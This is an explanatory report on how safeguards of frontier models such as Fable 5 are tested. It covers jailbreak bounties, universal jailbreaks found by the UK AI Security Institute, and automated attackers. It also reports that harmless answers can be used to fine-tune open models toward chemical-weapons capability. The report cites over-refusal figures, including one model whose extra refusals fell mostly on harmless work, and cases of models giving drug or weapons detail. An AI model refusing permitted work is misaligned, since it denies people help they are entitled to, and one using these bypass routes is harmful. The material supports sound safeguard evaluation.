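Fallbacks also made Fable 5 hard to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how independent testers dealt with a model that often passed their questions to Opus 4.8 or refused them.

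Vals AI, which compares models on practical tasks, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8's answers to blocked questions counted. When every refusal counted as a failure, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th, so about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score came from Opus 4.8. Across Vals AI's whole index, the two methods gave almost the same result, 75.14% and 74.92%, because few of the other questions involved a blocked field.

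On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, about 35% of tasks triggered the safeguards. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model had done the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, compared with 17.6% of those that Opus took over. ARC Prize, which runs abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's 30-day data retention would have exposed its private questions.

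When Fable 5 returned in July, many ordinary users believed that Anthropic had made it worse. The testing company BridgeBench reran its tests and, according to paddo, found that the model had not changed but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), now has an option that retries declined requests and records which model wrote each answer, according to AISI's *Fallbacks*. Anthropic now tests Fable with its safeguards on, and on some benchmarks it counts each safeguard intervention as a zero.

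How to score a fallback depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a chat assistant should look at the combined score, since it measures the product they will use. A programmer who has not turned fallback on should count refusals as failures. To judge how much the block protects, a reader needs the unblocked model's score in the blocked field. Public benchmark organisations could not test Mythos 5, so they couldn't measure the block's effect themselves.

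## Testing the block inside its own domain

A developer can test a domain block in two ways. In a coverage test, it sends undisguised harmful requests and counts how many the classifiers flag. In red-teaming, attackers may disguise their requests however they like.

Anthropic's classifiers do well on coverage. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working exploits, and the classifiers intervened in 407 of 410 runs. They intervened after an average of 27 turns (steps of the model's work) out of a possible 300, so the model had usually already started on the task. In September, Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top score on a separate coverage test of prohibited and high-risk requests. But someone who knows about the block will not ask so openly, and only red-teaming can show how well the block works against them.

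### Setting the target and grading the answers

Red-teamers need a fixed list of things to get out of the model, because otherwise any embarrassing answer could count as a success. For its weapons classifiers, Anthropic used eight or ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To show that a jailbreak was universal, an attacker had to use it to get detailed answers to every question.

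The company tested Fable 5's cybersecurity block with tasks, such as creating ransomware or compromising a target system, instead of questions. It chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so if an attacker failed, the safeguards were a more likely cause than the model's lack of skill.

A program can often check whether an exploit works, but answers to questions are harder to judge because a jailbroken model may seem to comply while giving vague or wrong information. Cunningham and colleagues, following the method of the 2025 team, put each question to a model without safeguards. They used its answer to write a rubric listing the specific points a full answer should contain, and had a language model score the attacker's answer against it. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as much as the unprotected model's.

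The rubric is a better measure of how detailed an answer is than of how dangerous it is. An answer missing half its steps might be useless to someone trying to follow it, or they might easily find the missing steps elsewhere. The rubric also can't show whether the instructions would work in a laboratory.

The comparison with an unprotected model is still useful because some jailbreaks make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks, of a kind that had beaten the older classifiers, on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker who gets past the block may therefore end up with a less capable model than the one the block protects. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a third that reduces the model's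 ability even less.

### The 2025 bounty and public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack the prototype weapons classifiers. According to Anthropic, 183 took an active part over two months. Participants could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of ten questions they got answered.

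Anthropic usually describes the effort as more than 3,000 hours. The researchers' central estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs calibrated against participants' reports.

No attacker got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail the unprotected model gave. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the most successful attacker got six answers. But the prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be sold, so the bounty showed only that a very strict classifier was hard to beat.

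Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Six answers out of ten would be of little use to a novice, but a team with its own scientists might need only one.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two.

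Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal. It considered a second borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of an answer to pass the last question. The other two participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix any weakness it found.

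The grader also made mistakes. It refused to mark about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if regraded. Because only four people reached the end, a few errors could have mattered, so the company regraded the submissions of the two participants who had stopped one question short.

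The results are compatible, although attackers found a universal jailbreak in the demonstration and none in the bounty. If attackers find successes at random at a steady rate, finding none in 4,720 hours rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 1,600 hours (4,720 ÷ 3). The demonstration's rate was lower, at one in 3,700 hours, so these results would be unsurprising even if the two systems were equally strong.

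### The 1,700 hours spent on the 2026 system

Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar bounty on each of the four classifier designs they compared, with a top prize of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted any attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions as a serious bypass, which partly addresses Willison's objection. The table gives the results.

| Design | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Bypasses that answered all eight |
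|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design, which is the finished system. The one serious bypass took 30 hours to find. Anthropic announced that this system had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach it had tested, "with no universal jailbreak yet discovered".

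The finished system had the lowest rate, at about one serious bypass per 198,000 attempts, compared with one per 53,000 for the oldest design. But that rate is based on a single bypass. If the finished system had been as easy to break as the oldest one, attackers would have found an average of 3.7 serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts, and about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The result therefore favours the new design but does not prove that it is stronger.

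For the last two designs, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with their rubrics, and paid relatively more for universal jailbreaks. These changes probably made the later attackers more effective, so the newer designs may be better than they look in the table.

Test results for the two-stage cascade depended heavily on who was attacking. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

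Anthropic was right to include the word "yet" in its January announcement. On 17 February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Why testers measure time and cost

The AI Security Institute has been testing AI developers' safeguards, often in partnership with the developers, since before most companies had a domain block. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The forbidden information it extracted with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given.

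Every system the Institute tested would have had the same pass-or-fail result, but the time its experts needed varied widely. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got one leading model to answer requests related to biological weapons. For another model, released six months later, the same kind of request took more than seven hours of expert work, about 40 times as long, and a newly invented jailbreak. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

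The extra hours deter some attackers more than others. Almost anyone can spend 10 minutes copying a known trick. Inventing a new one takes skill that most people don't have, but a state programme could easily assign an expert to it for a day. A longer attack also triggers the classifiers more often, which gives the developer more chances to notice the account and close it.

The Institute's comparison covers only two models, so it can't establish an industry-wide trend. The Institute found that progress was uneven. Biological misuse was among the best-defended areas, but some recent systems still gave way to basic, widely available jailbreaks. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. The Institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort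 a company puts into building and testing its defences, so the company's next model may be easier to attack if it puts in less effort.

Measuring time has a weakness too, because once someone publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to invent, the next person can use it in minutes. Expert hours therefore show how long a block is likely to hold before it first fails. After that, protection depends on how quickly the developer learns of the jailbreak and fixes the weakness.

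The Institute argues that even a temporary barrier is valuable because it gives governments and defenders time to prepare. Capabilities now limited to the most advanced models become cheaper to reproduce every year, so dangerous ones will eventually spread to systems with weaker safeguards. Strong blocks on the leading models delay that spread.

More recent tests show the same variation. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the Institute's red team had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking advice in about six hours. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranked four leading models, tested under identical conditions, by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.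 Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

The price of breaking a model is easier to compare than the expert hours it takes, because testers differ in skill. But if testers fail to break a model, the test gives only a minimum price. Fable 5 may cost slightly more to break than the testers spent, or a thousand times more.

### Fable 5's cybersecurity block

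Anthropic said it expected Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and that it would update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Predicting how long the classifiers will hold up is better than calling them "robust", because a test can prove the prediction wrong.

Several groups tested the block before the June 2026 launch. Some attacked Fable 5 itself, and the others attacked Opus 4.8 with almost the same safeguards added.

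| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions within hours; later, some longer malicious work, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
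| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five more seeking a universal one | One exploit for the Firefox browser and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

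The table omits two other testers because Anthropic gives no figure for their effort. ALICE could not complete any task but found that the classifiers blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently. The other tester, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests.

The unnamed partner's result seems to conflict with the Institute's, since the Institute got answers to single questions within hours. Most likely, the Institute wrote a new jailbreak and the partner reused old ones, which Anthropic could have included in its training data. A test with public jailbreaks mainly measures whether the developer has kept up with them.

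Whether the block met Anthropic's own standard depends on what counts as breaking the block. The Institute got single answers about finding and exploiting software flaws within a few hours, far less than the several days in that standard. After two more days, it still could not get the model to carry out long attacks reliably. Anthropic cares most about long tasks, because they would let one attacker do damage at scale, and it weighted the classifiers' training towards them. A skilled intruder might still find the single answers useful.

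The Institute described its findings as interim and was still improving its attack when Anthropic released the model. It also warned against comparing the times with those from its other tests, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. These few hours therefore can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biology.

Trajectory Labs did better than its "no universal jailbreak" result suggests. Its Firefox exploit was one of the harder results in the table, since Opus 4.8 seldom managed a full Firefox exploit in Anthropic's own tests, even without safeguards. The company had developed the attack against an earlier version of the classifiers and needed five days to make it work against the launch version. It then spent about five days on the automated technique that the Institute had announced in February, with some success on single answers and limited progress on longer tasks.

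Anthropic's automated attacker is a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 that can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else whenever the classifiers block it. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 with that model's normal safeguards, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Because the same attacker faced all three models, this is the best evidence that Fable 5's block was much stronger than earlier ones. The result is weaker evidence about human experts, who can invent methods that the automated attacker wouldn't. Anthropic says some of the tasks were simple and dual-use, so it doesn't regard the 5% success rate as a significant weakness.

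All of these tests concern cybersecurity, so they do not measure how hard it is to bypass the much broader biology block that Fable 5 had at launch.

### What 2,000 failed attempts prove

The private bounty shows how to read a result of zero. Suppose that each attempt has the same small chance p of success, and that the attempts are independent of each other. The chance that all 2,000 fail is then:

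(1 − p)^2,000

The highest success rate that fits the result with 95% confidence is the value of p at which the chance of no successes in 2,000 attempts equals 0.05. That value is about 0.0015, or 0.15%. When there are no successes, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a close approximation, here 3 ÷ 2,000 = 0.15%.

Even if the success rate is below 0.15%, attackers may succeed by trying many times. The result does not rule out a true rate of 0.1%, at which someone who made another 2,000 attempts would have about an 86% chance of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

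The attempts are not really independent, either, because one person may send 100 variations of an idea that was never going to work. Suppose 20 people (an invented number) had each made 100 of the 2,000 submissions. If success depends on a person's skill, the effective sample size is 20, not 2,000. Zero successes among 20 people is compatible with as many as 14% of such people being able to break the block.

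The calculation also applies only if later attackers resemble the testers. In the private bounty, Anthropic required participants to verify their identity and kept the programme short, which limited the number of attempts. Participants in both bounties had no direct API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks. Unlike Anthropic's own automated attacker, they also could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. The bounty platform probably attracted skilled people, but a state agency could hire better ones, give them better tools and let them work for months.

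The table shows how large this effect can be. In the public bounty, participants succeeded twice in about 1,000 hours, both times on simpler tasks. The Institute's experts got answers to single questions within a few hours. The comparison is rough because the two groups had different goals and attacked slightly different systems, but a success rate from one group can't be applied to the other.

A developer's report that testers found no universal jailbreak covers only those testers, working under those rules for that long, and it uses the developer's definition of universal. It is good evidence that a casual attacker will fail, but it gives much less assurance about a well-funded team. It also doesn't rule out partial jailbreaks, and the Fable 5 tests found several.

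### From universal to severe jailbreaks

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the claim, saying it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. The term comes from the draft severity scale it published in July, which SecurityBrief UK describes as running from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find it.

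Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to find and easy to use, on a model that gives high uplift. This standard is more useful than universality alone, because a universal jailbreak for a weak model matters little. But a universal jailbreak that took a specialist two months to find might not count as critical, and it could still be exactly what a state wants.

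Each company that writes its own scale can also decide what counts as critical. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, proposed a common scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores four similar qualities from zero to three and gives the most weight to the capability an attacker gains. The Forum was still collecting comments and advised against relying on the first version.

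Fable 5.1 was about as hard for Anthropic's automated attacker to break as Fable 5. The company had changed the task set since June and rerun the older models, so the new scores are not comparable with the earlier 5%.

The outside testers found little. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, which also runs the bounties, used an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. In 24 other scenarios, each with a file containing a known flaw, it got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws, which the rules now allow, but never got a working exploit.

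Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It never got a complete exploit from the model alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic reviewed each one. In one, the model had only found and repaired a flaw, which the rules permit. According to Anthropic, the rules also allowed the testers' requests in the other ten, and six of those sessions produced no working exploit.

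The remaining four ended in a working exploit, but a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic doesn't treat these as serious failures of the block, partly because it expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 gave the testers almost no uplift. The same testers could check this expectation by attempting the four tasks in the same number of hours using only the weaker model.

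## Testing the domains the classifier does not cover

Red-teaming inside the blocked domain does not show what an attacker could get from neighbouring domains. To test those, a developer first has to decide which domains count, because people use "neighbouring domain" to mean three different things.

Sometimes the uncovered domain is another harmful subject that has no classifier of its own. A developer might use a classifier for biology and rely on refusal training for harassment or illegal drugs. The tester then wants to know how easily someone can get the model to help with those harms.

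A "neighbouring domain" may instead mean a nearby science whose knowledge carries over to the blocked one. A chemist who learns to make medicines picks up skills that would also help in making a poison, and every question along the way can be harmless. The tester has to find out how much answers about the unblocked science help with the blocked goal.

The phrase can also mean a legitimate task that closely resembles a blocked one, such as repairing a flaw in a program. The Fable 5 bypass that researchers reported in June 2026, covered in the next section, involved such a task.

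A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of good results on the others. For example, a model could refuse every request for help with a scam and still teach a lot of useful chemistry.

### One model, two subjects

The clearest public comparison between a guarded subject and unguarded ones comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its experts attacked a single model twice, once for help with biological misuse and once for help with other kinds of harm, and timed how long they took to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, put the times at about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for the other subjects. (The Institute's comparison of two models on biology also includes a time of 10 minutes, but that was for an older model's biology safeguards.)

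Both times are for the same model, so general capability cannot explain the thirtyfold gap. Davies attributes the gap to targeted investment. Companies have built separate classifiers, and trained their models to resist attack, for a small set of the most dangerous requests. This fits the Institute's finding that capability explains little of the difference in robustness between models.

Some of the gap might remain even if companies spent equally on every subject. The Institute points out that misuse may be easier to defend against in areas with few harmless applications, because a strict safeguard there inconveniences few people. For example, growing a dangerous pathogen has far fewer harmless uses than writing a persuasive email, which can also be used for fraud.

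The comparison covers one unnamed model and groups all the other harms together, so it can't show which of them is least protected. Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough" measure. The figures date from 2025, before Fable 5 existed. No post listed on the Institute's blog up to late October 2026 announces a newer comparison across subjects.

Protection also varies between companies and with the kind of access a user has. According to Davies, the Institute's experts needed about 30 minutes to break some recent models and about 5 hours to break others. According to a summary published with his talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A domain block protects only models that the developer hosts, because anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without the classifiers. They can also easily remove its trained refusals, and the developer cannot repair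 a copy on someone else's computer.

The Institute has also studied removing hazardous data before training, a safeguard that stays with the weights. In October 2026 it reported that this was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but would not necessarily survive further training by a user.

Coverage can be uneven even within a guarded subject. The Institute found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without a jailbreak, in categories where other requests were well defended. A tester who tries only a few requests in a field could easily miss such a gap.

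### Why a weak guard next door is not a way back in

The 10-minute result does not show a way around the biology block. A jailbreak that gets the model to write abusive messages has beaten the model's refusal training, but if the attacker then uses it to ask about a pathogen, the biology classifier still checks the exchange. The experts presumably took 5 hours because they had to beat that classifier as well.

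Answers about an uncovered domain provide a way around the classifier only if they help with the blocked goal. In most harmful domains they would not. For example, knowing how to harass someone online does not help anyone grow a virus. Fraud is less clear, because someone who needs restricted materials might want to deceive a supplier, but the question in that case is whether one project can draw on several domains.

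Harm in a domain the classifier does not cover still matters. If a model helps criminals defraud thousands of people, its strong biology block does not protect the victims. Developers concentrate on biology because the worst outcome there is much worse, which is a reason to put more effort into biology but not to leave the other domains untested.

### What a system card reports about other harms

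The system card for Fable 5 gives figures on harms that Anthropic guards against mainly through refusal training. Anthropic sent the model plainly worded harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy, and measured the share of replies that did not help with the harm. It also sent the model harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects and counted how many it refused.

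| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, with its classifiers | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Mythos 5, the same model without them | 97.09% | 0.03% |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 0.40% |
| Fable 5 in the Claude app | 98.51% | 0.49% |

The first two rows differ by 0.15 percentage points, which is within the margin of error, so the classifiers made no measurable difference to these harms overall. Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, did slightly better on harmful requests than either of those rows, which again suggests that greater capability doesn't bring better protection.

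Fable 5 did better on harmful requests in the Claude app, where Anthropic adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation). Harmful answers fell from about 31 to 15 per 1,000 harmful requests, but refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1 to 49 per 10,000. Developers face the same trade-off when they set a classifier's threshold, although the refusal rate here stayed far below that of the early biology block.

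These figures are for people who ask openly. The Institute's experts were trying to get past the safeguards, so a model could refuse 97 out of 100 plain requests and an expert could still get past its safeguards in 10 minutes.

The averages also hide weak spots, some of which Anthropic's reviewers found by reading transcripts. Mythos 5 gave specific guidance on using illegal drugs when it judged that the person would take them anyway. It gave more technical background on conventional weapons than an opening question called for, and it handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic dealt with much of this by changing the app's system prompt. Companies that build their own products on the model have to write their own system prompts, so they may not get the same protection.

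In its tests of longer conversations, Anthropic grades each area with a separate rubric. Some rubrics are harder than others, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas. Readers therefore can't use the card to tell which area is weakest.

### Whether a guard reacts to an unfamiliar subject

A safeguard may stop some requests that its developer did not train it to stop, because requests for help with different crimes share some features. Researchers have tested this on general-purpose guard models, which screen for many kinds of harm, with mixed results.

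*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. The researchers used a public collection of prompts that sorts the unsafe ones into 16 topics. They removed every example of four randomly chosen topics and trained a classifier on the rest. On three of the four missing topics, it did about as well as a version trained on all 16.

Other papers found worse results. *RSafe* (2025) reports that guard models trained on a fixed list of categories often fail to recognise harmful content from a new one. The paper proposes a guard that reasons about whichever categories the user names at the time, so a developer could add a category without retraining. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), a guard that reads the main model's activations did worse on kinds of harm that its small training set did not cover. Adding a small number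 of examples from the missing category, such as 50, improved it.

In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), linear probes and similar monitors generalised fairly well to three new sets of prompts. But many of the prompts they flagged were labelled harmless in the new sets, mainly because the compilers of those sets defined harm differently. Some of the apparent failure to generalise may therefore reflect different definitions of harm.

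New prompts can affect a classifier's accuracy as much as a new topic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models' accuracy on public test prompts and on newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points. The researchers suspect that some models' training data included the public prompts. Testers should therefore write new requests to see how a classifier behaves outside its domain.

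The encouraging result on unseen topics probably doesn't apply to a domain block, because that guard had learned about a dozen kinds of harm and could pick up what they shared, while a domain classifier learns only one. The result from adding 50 examples is more useful, because it suggests that a developer could extend a guard with little extra data. But the researchers illustrated this with sexual content, which is much easier to recognise than risky research, and a dual-use science would probably need far more examples.

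Refusal training also depends on what it covers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorted its training and test prompts into categories of harm and measured how often three models gave harmful answers after training.

| Categories of harm | Harmful answers, standard training | Harmful answers, staged training |
|---|---|---|
| Each under 5% of the training data | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| Each 5% or more of the training data | 16.5% | 4.4% |

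With standard training, the models gave harmful answers 1.8 times as often in the categories with little training data as in the others. Staged training cut both rates by about three-quarters, but the ratio between them barely changed (1.7). The categories with little training data may also have been harder, so the amount of training data may not explain all of the difference.

### Whether knowledge from a nearby field carries over

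For a nearby science, the tester has to judge the content of harmless answers. A refusal rate doesn't help, because the model is supposed to answer questions in that science.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, ran the most direct public test. They wanted to know whether harmless answers from a guarded model could improve an open-weight model's performance on tasks related to chemical weapons. They used the same eight tasks that Sharma and colleagues had set in their public demonstration. The result is the share of the gap between the two models that the open one recovered:

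share recovered = (improved open model − original open model) ÷ (strong model − original open model)

If the original open model scored 2, the strong model 6 and the improved open model 3, the share recovered would be (3 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2), or 25%.

The open models recovered about 25% to 39% of the gap. Textbook material helped much less, and in some cases the open model got worse, so the improvement did not come simply from public information.

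The share of the gap recovered depended on the field of the harmless answers. Answers about organic synthesis, the field closest to the target, recovered 33.7%, while those about biology recovered 16.9% and those about inorganic chemistry 11.2%. Kaunismaa and colleagues find this quick drop with distance somewhat promising for defenders, because a developer might need to restrict only the subjects closest to the blocked one.

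Biology recovered slightly more than inorganic chemistry, although most people would place inorganic chemistry closer to chemical weapons. The difference of 5.7 points is about the size of its standard error (5.4), so it may be due to chance. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that carry-over follows the boundaries between academic fields.

The safeguards reduced the carry-over. When the researchers used harmful answers from the same strong model, the open model recovered 50.9% of the gap, so restricting it to harmless answers removed about a third of the gain. But harmless answers from a newer model, Claude 4 Opus, recovered 71.1% of the gap to the older model, more than the older model's own harmful answers did. A classifier that keeps blocking the same range of topics is therefore likely to protect less with each new generation of models.

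A domain classifier did not prevent this. Kaunismaa and colleagues repeated the test on the system that Sharma and colleagues had built, which refused 99.92% of their harmless questions about synthesis. The open model still recovered 49.0% of the gap, because the classifier allowed questions on other harmless subjects that involved some of the same knowledge. It had recovered 47.2% when the harmless answers came from an unguarded model. Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that the classifiers give essentially no protection in some domains, and that protecting those domains would mean blocking everyday content.

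These percentages warrant caution. They come from a language model's grading of written answers, and nobody tried the answers in a laboratory. Recovering 39% of a gap in scores does not mean someone is 39% of the way to a weapon. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. The test does not show what one person would gain by reading harmless answers one at a time, because the benefit came from using many of them to improve another model. Fable 5's distillation classifier targets this kind of copying, so it may also help protect the chemistry block.

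### Chemistry compared with biology

Anthropic's block on Fable 5 covers both chemistry and biology, and the company's own tests suggest that leaving chemistry out would have been a mistake. Specialists who tested the unblocked model on chemical weapons rated its help at or near specialist level, higher than the median rating for biology. In a separate trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three had only the internet. The group with the model got significantly more help, although a comparison group of three is very small. Anthropic rated the uplift as moderate overall and noted practical obstacles to scaling up that the model could not solve.

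Safeguards on chemistry have sometimes been weak. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes tests of models available in mid-2025. The models scored high on hazardous chemical knowledge across companies and model sizes, but most of their safety scores were below 0.6 out of 1. Those models are now old, and a high score on a knowledge test does not mean that a model can guide someone through a procedure.

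None of these tests measured whether help with one science carries over to the other. The specialists judged how much the chemistry help contributed to a chemical weapon, not whether it would also help with a biological one. Chemistry could therefore be a dangerous subject without its own classifier in one company's product, a source of knowledge for the biology block in another's, or both.

One result about non-scientific help is relevant to carry-over between domains. The biology red-teamers had praised the model's help with procurement, and the chemical specialists also listed planning how to acquire materials and avoid attention among the three areas where its help was concentrated. They said this help covered things a scientific expert would miss.

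### How little is public

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested one blocked goal. There appears to be no comparable public test of a biology block as wide as Fable 5's, or of a cybersecurity block. The Institute has begun to study one related route, from programming into biology. In October 2026 it published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information, and what that means for controls on who may use those tools.

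Bengio and colleagues report important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because models change faster than anyone can test them under realistic conditions. As with the detailed biology rules, a developer may be right to keep a list of the most useful neighbouring subjects private, but it could still publish the method and overall result and let a body such as the Institute check the details privately.

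### A test at graded distances

A tester can measure both the block and the carry-over by sending matched requests at increasing distances from the boundary. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a biology benchmark, already provides much of the design. It contains 47 sets of three requests, and the requests in each set describe the same protein-design task but differ in the target protein. The target is a human protein with no known security concern in the benign version, a protein from a serious pathogen in the borderline version, and one from a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin in the dual-use version.

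Because the rest of the task stays the same, a change in the refusal rate most likely comes from the change of target. The researchers also checked that the three versions were about equally long and that no technical term appeared in only one of them. They added 15 requests that any model should refuse and a group of programming tasks that a well-tuned model should almost never refuse. They sent every request five times to each of 19 models.

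The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same requests. The refusal rate says little by itself, because a model that refuses everything has a high rate and no judgement. Weidener and colleagues therefore used a measure of separation called Youden's J. Applied to the two outer tiers, it amounts to:

J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused

J is the difference between a model's refusal rates on dual-use and benign requests. A model that refuses 95% of dual-use requests and 90% of benign ones has a J of only 0.05, while one that refuses 80% and 2% refuses less overall but has a J of 0.78. In the benchmark, Grok 4.20 separated the tiers best, with a J of 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests, so its extra refusals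 fell mostly on harmless work.

Testers should also record partial answers and reason codes. In *RefusalBench*, half of the 18 models classed as frontier models gave hedged, partial help on dual-use requests, which a count of refusals misses. The same reason code accompanied 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals, which suggests that a filter around the model was more responsible than the model's own reasoning. Testers should keep the system prompt the same throughout, because rewording it moved refusal rates by up to 6.7 points for the Anthropic models tried and by 27 to 87 points for the others.

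The authors work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and treat refusals mainly as an obstacle to research. Their benchmark measures whether a model answers, and it stays within biology. To test neighbouring domains, a developer would have to include other fields and score what the answers are worth:

1. Choose a few blocked goals and, with specialists, list the points at which someone pursuing them would need help.
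2. Write matched requests for each point in four bands: the core of the blocked field, its edge, the nearest open field and a distant field. Keep the length, tone and type of task the same.
3. Send every request several times to the public model and to the same model without its classifiers. Record whether the system blocked it and which model wrote the answer.
4. Give the answers to specialists who don't know which band they came from. Ask how much each one helps with the blocked goal, beyond what a search engine or a weaker public model provides.
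5. Report the pass rate and the usefulness for each band separately.

A tester needs the unblocked model in step 3 to tell whether an unhelpful answer was due to the classifiers or to the model's own limits. The distant band provides a baseline, since any usefulness the specialists find there is probably due to generous scoring.

Step 4 is the hardest to do well because specialists are expensive and automatic graders make mistakes. Kaunismaa and colleagues planted realistic errors in good answers to test two kinds of grader. A rubric based on expected technical terms lowered the score for only 10.5% of the errors, while a language model that compared each answer with reference answers caught 50.9%. When chemical weapons experts judged pairs of answers, the comparison method agreed with them 88% of the time and the rubric 75%, but always choosing the longer answer agreed 72% of the time. Even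 the better grader missed about half the planted errors, so specialists should at least check a sample.

### Counting useful answers, then weighing them

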